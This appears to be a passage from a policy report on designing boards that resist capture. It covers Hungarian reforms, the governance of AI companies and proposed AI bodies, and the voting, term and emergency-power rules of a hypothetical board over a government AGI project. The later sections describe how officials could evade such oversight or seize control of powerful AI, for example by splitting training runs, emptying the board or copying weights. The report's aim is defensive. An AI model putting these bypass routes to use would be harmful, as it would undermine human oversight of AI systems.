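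The age limit is also difficult to defend because it removed judges for being old, whatever their record and however they had been appointed, much as Fidesz had done to ordinary judges in 2011. Fazekas and her colleagues would have ended the terms of every judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement, which would have removed more people but on a criterion connected to the capture. The twelve-year limit for members of parliament looks more partisan, because it bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from the next election and affects a new party like Tisza far less.

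An override is most convincing when the reformers also give up the power to fill the seats alone. Tisza limited its own influence by shortening constitutional judges' terms to nine years without reelection and letting the judges choose their own president again. But it kept the nomination system that Fidesz created. Népszava reported in September that Tisza alone had nominated the new judges, without public consultation, although most commentators thought them well qualified and independent. Choosing good candidates does not solve the problem, because the next party with a two-thirds majority can use the same system to choose bad ones.

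Members of the new Media Council serve shorter terms (five years for the president and four for the others), and opposition parties can nominate candidates, but Parliament must still elect them. In September it chose the president, three Tisza nominees and one from the far-right Our Homeland party, but rejected the candidates of Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats (infoGyőr, 2026). It rejected them again in October, and the two parties had to find new candidates (Benics, 2026, *A Mi Hazánk jelöltjét beválasztották a Médiatanácsba*).

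When Tisza rejected opposition candidates for a separate public-media board on 8 September, its committee vice chair, Márk Radnai, said it could not accept people who had taken part in Fidesz's propaganda, according to Népszava's *Megszavazta a parlament a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait* (2026). That is a reasonable objection to particular people, but the opposition's right to nominate does not guarantee it a seat if the majority can reject every name. Fixed eligibility rules, applied by someone outside the governing party, would exclude unsuitable candidates without giving the majority a veto.

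Removing members only when their successors take office would also help. Fazekas and her colleagues proposed this for the president of Hungary's supreme court. If the same rule applied to a whole board and nominations needed opposition support, the board would keep working and the reformers could not fill it alone. But the opposition could protect the old members by refusing to agree on successors, as Spain's People's Party did, so the rule would need a fallback that neither side controls.

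On 11 and 12 December 2026, the Venice Commission is due to consider questions about the Hungarian removals, according to Sereg (2026) in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. Its answer will come too late for the judges who have already left, but it could influence the new constitution that Tisza has promised to write with wider consultation.

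## What appointment rules do existing and proposed AI boards use?

Most lawmakers and companies setting up AI boards have divided the power to appoint members, but have not added staggered terms or a party-balance rule. They can still choose the first rules, whereas Hungary's reformers had to rebuild boards that one party already controlled.

### California's Board of Frontier Models

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members with the state Senate's consent: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear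 weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of any background.

No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. This rule would have left fewer candidates for the industry seat, because people who work for the largest AI developers usually own shares in them. Someone from a company too small for the law to cover could have served.

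Whoever appointed a member could have dismissed them at will, and no member could have served more than eight consecutive years. A new governor could therefore have dismissed five of the nine members on taking office, but not the other four, and the replacements would have needed the Senate's consent. At-will removal does less damage to divided appointment when each institution can dismiss only its own appointees than when one official can dismiss every member, as the president can at the federal agencies affected by *Slaughter*.

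The bill also barred members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone. That would have been hard to enforce, since a member who can lose the job at any time has reason to follow the appointer's wishes even without instructions.

The board's main power was to approve or reject rules and guidance that a state agency wrote, including requirements for safety audits. The agency also had to update the computing power threshold above which the law covered a model. If no new threshold was in force by January 2027, the original would have continued to apply, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A deadlocked board would have left the law in place, and it would have covered more models as developers spent more on training.

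Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor, 2024) mentions the board, but he objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, not to how the board would be chosen.

### California's privacy agency

The bill's appointment rules resemble those of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020. The agency enforces the state's privacy law and can regulate how businesses use automated decision-making. According to Counsel Stack's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2026), the governor chooses the chair and one other member of the five-member board, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker choose one each. Members also serve at the pleasure of their appointers, for up to eight consecutive years.

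According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook*, board members must have relevant skills, particularly in privacy and technology. The first chair, Jennifer Urban, was a clinical law professor. The California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* states that the board appoints the agency's executive director. By contrast, SB 1047 would have let the governor choose and dismiss the person who ran the Board of Frontier Models.

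The privacy agency is therefore better protected from the governor than from a party. The governor chooses two of the five members and needs a third vote from someone else's appointee for a majority. But Democrats have controlled all four appointing institutions since the board began, and the law does not require any of them to choose a Republican. The rules are somewhat harder to change than an ordinary agency's, because the legislature may amend the voters' initiative only in ways that further its purpose.

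### CalCompute

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower AI safety law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It dropped the Board of Frontier Models but kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford their own. A 14-member consortium is to design it. The state's secretary of government operations, whom the governor appoints, chooses four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker chooses three members from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee chooses three from other interested groups, such as consumer advocates and ethicists.

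SB 1047 listed similar groups but let each appointer pick from any of them. The new law assigns groups to appointers, so the secretary can't fill all eight executive seats with technologists from industry, though the executive branch still chooses a majority of the board.

The consortium's section of the law, as published by Counsel Stack, contains no terms of office or removal rules. The consortium would dissolve after reporting to the legislature, by 1 January 2027, so staggered terms would serve no purpose. It cannot start work until the legislature funds it. A legislature can thus divide the appointments to a board and then prevent it from working by not funding it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, has been nominating candidates for the consortium and campaigning for its funding.

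### A federal commission divided between the parties

In 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced the National AI Commission Act. It proposed a commission of 20 people with experience in areas such as computer science, industry, labor and government. Democrats and Republicans would each have chosen ten members. The commission would have written three reports over about two years, recommending how the United States should regulate AI. Congress did not pass the bill.

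An even split would have been less risky for an advisory body like this than it is for the Federal Election Commission, because two sides that disagreed could have published separate recommendations and Congress could still have acted on either. Congressional leaders could also have lawfully chosen its members, since it would only have given advice.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, kept a form of divided appointment after it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through a special share. Shareholders elect the other three. Another special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes for those three seats, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed before the sale. The co-founders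 can therefore outvote public investors on all three.

The founders vote that share as a group. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A split among the founders would then give public investors a real say over three seats.

The Trust has five places, and its members fill them by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit (Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders helped select the first trustees, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker (2026)). This method keeps investors and politicians from choosing trustees directly, but it has no outside check. Any three trustees who agreed could fill later vacancies with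 people who shared their views, and so keep control of four board seats indefinitely. Staggering the trustees' terms would not help much, because the same majority would fill each vacancy.

In August 2026 one trustee, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that his seat was still empty in October. A waiting period before trustees could take such jobs would give them less reason to please a future employer, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he had favored Anthropic as a trustee.

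The Trust cannot choose all four of its directors alone. For one seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's candidate and send the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reported, citing TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. The Trust therefore controls three seats outright, one short of a majority, and employees could settle a dispute over the fourth even though they work for the managers the board is meant to supervise.

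The Trust can also lose its majority through vacancies. When *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's charter in October, the Trust had left one of its four board seats empty since May. The board was split between three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

Even with a full board, the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management and must work through the directors they choose. Those directors could replace the chief executive, but the trustees could not themselves order the company to delay a model.

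### Who can change Anthropic's rules?

The Trust's power grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, which let the Trust elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details.

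The October charter offered more protection than this suggests, since converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But the agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished, and loops suspected that it contained another way to dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust is a strong check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who run the company. It would be most useful if the founders and staff were on different sides of a conflict.

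Anthropic also plans to use staggered terms once most founders have left and their special share no longer exists. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once used this method widely to resist takeovers. If the Trust's share had also disappeared, a hostile investor who could win every shareholder vote would need two annual elections to gain a majority of seven seats split into groups of two, two and three. Without staggering, the investor would need only one.

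### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, alone can appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI recorded this power in an agreement with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The agreement makes the arrangement harder to abandon than an ordinary company policy, because a public official has an interest in enforcing it.

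The agreement also lets the Foundation's safety committee stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee must choose to intervene, however, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power to stop a release.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors fill vacancies on their own board. Many also sit on the company's board, so they are in effect supervising themselves. Stokel-Walker quotes the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill, who worries that the potential profits will influence them. OpenAI has kept some Foundation directors off the company's board, including Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Christiano attends the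 company's board meetings without a vote.

OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt that formal appointment powers are effective. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, which it had the power to do. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's designated seat gives employees a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to leave.

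### Plans for an AGI project

Published plans for a state or international AGI project contain much less detail about appointments. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, published two relevant papers in 2025. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a few people seize power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation earlier coups required. They want several institutions to oversee the most capable systems, so that no small group has sole access to them. The paper does not set out a board with seats, terms and a voting rule.

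The other paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, draws on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Under Intelsat's permanent agreements, in force from 1973, each member with a large enough investment chose a governor, and members with smaller investments could combine to choose one. Governors' votes depended on how much their members had invested, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total.

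An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route, because the others had only 60%. On a board of 25, however, 22 governors could still have outvoted it by the second route, so the largest investor had great influence but no absolute veto.

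These rules would help stop one country from capturing an international AGI project, but they would not stop one person from capturing a country's vote, because each member decided for itself how to pick its governor. The US seat belonged to Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. If a president could choose and dismiss the US governor of an AGI project at will, they would control the whole US share.

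### How often the rules appear together

| Body | Divided appointment | Staggered terms | Party-balance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Frontier Models, 9 seats (vetoed) | Yes: 5, 2 and 2 | No | No |
| California Privacy Protection Agency, 5 seats | Yes: 2, 1, 1 and 1 | No | No |
| CalCompute consortium, 14 seats | Yes: 8, 3 and 3 | No, temporary body | No |
| National AI Commission, 20 seats (not passed) | Yes: 10 and 10 | No, temporary body | Yes |
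| Anthropic's Trust, 5 seats | No, trustees choose trustees | No, one-year terms | No |
| Anthropic's board, 7 seats | Yes: 4 and 3 | Only after the founders' share ends | No |
| OpenAI's company board | No, the Foundation chooses all | No protection, since the Foundation can remove anyone | No |
| Intelsat's board | Yes, among members | No | No |

None of these bodies combines all three rules. Six of the eight divide appointments, but only the proposed federal commission also balances the parties, and it would have lasted about two years. No public body in the table has staggered terms. Staggering would do little to protect California's two permanent boards while appointers can dismiss their own members at will.

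A party-balance rule is less useful for the companies, since the people most likely to capture their boards are founders, managers and investors. California can't justify omitting the rule on those grounds, because one party has held all the appointing institutions there for years.

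## How could the board of a government AGI project be designed?

There is no record of an AGI project board at work, so any design for one has to rely on evidence from regulators, election commissions and courts. That evidence may not carry over well, because the board would do different work.

### How the work differs from a regulator's

Regulators make hundreds of decisions, and their successors can reverse most of them. An AGI project board might make only a few major decisions a year, and some would be permanent. If it released a model's weights, the numbers that a trained AI system runs on, people could copy them and no later board could take them back. A party might therefore need to win only one vote, rather than control the board for years.

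Much of the work would also be secret, which would weaken minority-party members. Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* describes them questioning the majority at open meetings, issuing public statements and demanding analysis from staff. On a classified project they could still question the staff, but telling the public what they learned might be a crime.

The best argument against having a board at all is that one person can decide faster. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court quoted Alexander Hamilton's view that a plural executive diminishes "activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Hamilton was defending a single president, but a general could make the same objection to nine people voting on whether to use a powerful AI system during a cyberattack.

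Customs would offer little protection, because control of AGI could be worth far more than the goodwill a president loses by breaking them. Senate Republicans set aside the custom of pairing nominees over one seat on the FCC. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project could grow into a world government. It also warns that the chief executive of a private developer could outwit the board or collude with it, and the head of a government project might do the same.

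### What the board would decide

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give a civilian board the power to stop a US project at set checkpoints. The board would vote before a large training run, before the fine-tuning that follows it, before anyone in the project used the model, and whenever the model was to get access to more systems or data. Each time, technical teams would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and the board would need a supermajority to let them continue.

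She would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic decisions to others, partly to avoid concentrating power in the board. But a model could pass every safety test and still obey one person, so a board meant to prevent capture would also have to control who can use the weights and what basic instructions the system follows.

The table shows one way to set the thresholds for a board of nine. Decisions that are harder to undo need more votes.

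| Decision | Votes needed | If the board does not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run above a set size | 6 | The run does not start |
| Deploy a model or give it new permissions | 6 | The model gets no new uses |
| Renew a deployment every six months | 6 | The deployment ends |
| Give a person or agency access to the weights | 6 | Nobody gains access |
| Release the weights publicly | 7 | The weights stay secret |
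| Set or change the system's basic instructions | 7 | The old instructions stay |
| Stop a run or withdraw a permission | 4 | The activity continues until its approval expires |
| Settle budgets, staffing and meeting rules | 5 | The old arrangements stay |

Four members can already block an approval that needs six votes, so the table lets the same number withdraw one.

Most of these defaults favor caution, but the default for instructions favors whoever wrote the first set. If those instructions made the system loyal to the president, a deadlock would keep them in place. The board should therefore have to approve the first set too. Similarly, a president could get a model approved, disable the board and keep using the model. Approvals that expire every six months would limit this.

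No default would seem neutral to everyone. A member who fears another country's AGI more than the project's own will think stopping is the dangerous choice.

### Nine seats, one opening each year

Suppose the board has nine members who each serve a single nine-year term, with one term ending every year. A president who fills every vacancy would appoint four members in a first term and would not have a majority until the fifth year, in a second term.

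That timetable assumes that members stay for the full nine years. If they stay 4.5 years on average, a president can expect to make eight appointments in four years (4 × 9/4.5). Some of these would replace the president's own earlier choices, but if every member is equally likely to leave in any given year, the president's appointees would still hold about 5.3 seats after four years. Such short stays are realistic, since Federal Reserve governors have served, on average, just under half a full term.

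Staggering also does little to protect the first board from capture, because the president in office when Congress creates it would normally choose all nine members. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some experts expect AGI before the end of the decade. If they are right, the project's most important decisions could come while most of the first members are still serving.

A cap of five members from one party would work from the first day, but it would later help a new president's party gain a simple majority quickly, as it does at the SEC. If the board had five opponents and four members of the president's party, the president would need to replace only one opponent, and there is a 56% chance that the first term to end would be an opponent's. The six-vote rule corrects for this by requiring a party with five seats to win at least one vote from outside the party.

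Congress set up a similar board for the US Postal Service. *Public Law 91-375* (1970) gave it nine governors, allowed no more than five from one party and let the president remove them only for cause. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Governance of the U.S. Postal Service* found that the service had become far less politicized. But the reform also took the service out of the cabinet, so the board rules may not have caused the change.

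Vacancies can also easily shrink a board of nine, as they have at the Postal Service. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted four empty seats in July 2025, and USPS has listed five vacancies at another time. With five governors in office, three could still hire or dismiss the postmaster general, because that takes only a majority of those in office. If major decisions had required six votes, the board could not have made any.

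### Firing the minority

In the United States, the most obvious attack on this design is to fire the minority members. Whether that works depends on how the law sets the voting threshold. The table compares a threshold of two thirds of sitting members with a fixed threshold of six votes, assuming that the president's party has five members who always vote together.

| Minority members left | Votes needed under the two-thirds rule | Can the five decide alone? | Position under the six-vote rule |
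|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | No | The five need one more vote |
| 3 | 6 | No | The five need one more vote |
| 2 | 5 | Yes | The five need one more vote |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | The five need the last minority member |
| 0 | 4 | Yes | The board cannot make major decisions |

Under the two-thirds rule, the president has to fire only two of the four. Under the six-vote rule, firing all four leaves the board unable to act, so the default outcome takes effect.

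Congress would have to write a fixed quorum into the law. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) examined 76 US boards and found that the statutes of 28 set a fixed quorum, while those of another 35 had no quorum rule. When those 35 boards wrote their own rules, they more often chose a quorum that shrinks with vacancies than a fixed one.

Copying the Federal Reserve's voting rule would be dangerous. Some of the Fed's decisions need five votes, but when fewer than five governors are in office, a unanimous vote of the remaining governors is enough. This helps a central bank keep working. If the president could fire members of an AGI project board, the same rule would give the president a reason to dismiss everyone except loyalists.

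Bednar and Phillips suggest a different rule, under which a board has no quorum unless members from at least two parties are in office. The minority members would not have to attend meetings, so they could not stop the board by staying away. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Todd Phillips calls the idea a "speed-bump", because a president could still fire the minority members, but doing so would leave the agency without a quorum until the Senate confirmed replacements.

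This is weaker than the six-vote rule, since five members could outvote a single outsider. But it would also cover routine decisions, which the five could otherwise make alone. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a simple majority approve new evaluation techniques and change reporting requirements, because a later vote can reverse these decisions. A captured majority could use that power to weaken the tests before a major vote, so any change that loosens the tests should need six votes.

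Freezing an agency when its board is emptied deters a president only if the president wants the agency's work to continue. It would not deter a president who dislikes the agency's mission. Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter* identifies this danger at the FEC. An AGI project board should therefore have to approve the project's activities in advance, so that emptying the board stops the project. A president who wanted the technology would then have a reason to keep the board working. A president who opposed the project could end it by firing four people. That would override Congress, but it would not give the president control of an AGI.

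### Other ways to defeat the board

A president could also empty the board by nominating nobody. With one term ending each year, a nine-member board would shrink to five in four years. Letting members stay after their terms end can prevent this. Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at US nuclear weapons sites, normally leave when their terms end. According to Bednar and Phillips, they may stay if the board would otherwise lose its quorum. The president must also nominate a successor within 180 days of a vacancy or explain the delay to the Senate. These rules help against neglect, but a president who can dismiss members at will can also dismiss those who stay past their terms.

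The six-vote rule fails if one minority member secretly supports the president. If each of the four minority seats has an independent 10% chance of going to such a person, the chance of at least one on the board is 34%. A seven-vote rule would fail only if there were at least two, which has a 5% chance.

However, requiring seven votes would also block more good proposals. If each minority member has an independent 30% chance of supporting a proposal that the majority favors, the proposal passes 76% of the time under the six-vote rule and 35% under the seven-vote rule. The design therefore reserves the seven-vote rule for releasing weights and changing instructions. Feinstein and Hemel's evidence suggests that presidents now seldom appoint allies from the other party, but a president would have reason to look harder for such allies when filling this board.

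A party that controlled Congress and the presidency could change the law to add seats or lower the threshold. It would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, but a simple majority of senators can abolish that requirement.

The board might not notice an attempt to bypass it. The project's director could split a large training run into pieces below the board's threshold, give the president's aides access to the weights or start a second project at another agency. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centers, information and staff that on-site contractors have. She also proposes a separate audit team and a protected channel for staff who object. These measures depend on employees who know what is happening and are willing to report it, and there could be fewer such employees as AI does more of the work.

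Engineers could help enforce the board's votes by encrypting the weights so that nobody could use them without keys from six of the nine members. But the people running the system might still copy the weights while the model was in use. The encryption scheme would also need a process for replacing the keys of members who died or left, and an attacker could exploit that process.

### A US federal board after *Slaughter*

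The president could probably dismiss the board's members at will, and congressional leaders could not choose them. Congress would therefore have to rely mainly on Senate confirmation and voting rules.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress can still require quorums and supermajorities, though a board bound by them might act slowly or not at all. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for agencies.

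A post on Notice & Comment argues that *Slaughter* exposes quorum and party-balance rules to legal challenge. Phillips answers that a quorum rule protects nobody's job and so does not infringe the president's powers. This is a good answer for a financial regulator but a less secure one for a project with military uses, because a president could also argue that the power to command the armed forces rules out a board's veto.

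Congress should not expect the courts to strike down a whole law because one part is invalid. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court noted that in earlier cases it had removed an unlawful protection and left the rest of the statute in place. If Congress gave an AGI project board great power and protected its members from removal without cause, the board could therefore keep its power even if its members lost that protection. To avoid this, Congress could provide that the project's authority to train large models ends if a court strikes down the protection.

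### A country with several appointing institutions

A country whose constitution lets several institutions appoint members could use more of the design. The government, parliament and a body of senior judges or scientists might each fill three seats, with one seat opening every year and the institutions taking turns to fill it. A party that controlled two of those institutions but began with no allies on the board would need eight years to fill six seats.

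The country could also protect members from dismissal so that they could serve their full terms. Each institution's appointee should take office without anyone else's signature, to avoid delays like South Korea's. A party cap would be less important, and hard to apply in a country with many parties. The design would still fail if the government ignored the courts, as Poland's did, or if one party could rewrite the constitution alone, as in Hungary.

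### A project run by several states

An international project would have to guard against capture by its strongest member. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six states).

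The requirement that six founders agree is a more important check than the two-thirds vote. Votes depend on shares in the project, and companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought all of the 23% available to new investors and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, and could reach two thirds by itself. Forethought's draft treaty text includes the two-thirds vote but not the founders' agreement, which would be a serious omission in a final version.

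Votes alone would not stop a country from seizing the computers on its own territory, and half of the project's data centers would be in the United States. Forethought therefore proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding state could use. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree to unlock them. A president who captured the US seat would then control 52% of the votes but not the other founders' parts of the weights. However, if one founder could use the kill switches alone, it could threaten to shut the project down.

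| Rule | US federal board | Country with several appointing institutions | Treaty project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms | Weak, since the president can dismiss members | Strong if courts enforce protection from removal | Weak if governments can recall their representatives |
| Party cap | Limits appointments, but open to legal challenge | Less important | Little use |
| Separate appointing institutions | Unlawful if congressional leaders choose members | Strong unless one party controls most of them | Each state chooses its own representative |
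| Fixed number of votes | Main legal protection | Useful addition | Strong if it counts states as well as shares |
| Shared control of the weights | Useful against officials who ignore a vote | Useful against officials who ignore a vote | Needed against the host country |

### Expertise and secrecy

The Interim Committee, which advised the US president on nuclear energy in 1945, took advice from four physicists who were not full members. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the technical experts on an AGI project board to have full votes and to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. Appointers would find it hard to judge whether candidates understand this. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk.

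The rules that protect the board would also make it harder to staff. Many qualified people work for AI companies that might become the project's contractors, and a party cap would narrow the choice further. Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. A member chosen for that knowledge in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model, would have served until 2026 on a nine-year term. The board could mix AI specialists with people who have judged safety evidence in fields such as nuclear power. It could also rely on a separate team to estimate the risk of each step, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

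Nine board members and their aides would add to the number of people who could leak secrets, although many project employees could already do so. Minority members would need someone they could lawfully warn, such as the senior members of both parties on the congressional intelligence committees. The board could also publish its vote totals without describing the decisions, so that Congress could see when the board had split, for example six to three, and ask why.

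### Emergency powers

A slow board need not delay an emergency halt. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run. That person might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and the question would go to the board several hours later if the threat seemed credible. Requiring senior approval for longer pauses would make it harder for one employee to sabotage the project. The president could also order an immediate halt.

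Urgent permission to use a system is more dangerous. During a cyberattack, the president might want to give a model new access before six members could vote. The law could allow this for 72 hours, unless six members voted to extend it. If the president had emptied the board, the access would end after 72 hours because nobody could extend it.

Without further limits, a president could issue a new order every three days, or about 122 a year. The law should require a board vote before any second order in the same emergency. It should also bar the president from using these orders to change the system's basic instructions or to take irreversible steps, such as copying or releasing the weights.

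Seventy-two hours might still be long enough for a president to use a powerful system against political opponents. The emergency power would be safer if it covered only models and defensive uses that the board had approved in advance. Access should also shut off automatically at the deadline, because a president who wanted to keep using the system could otherwise order staff to extend it.
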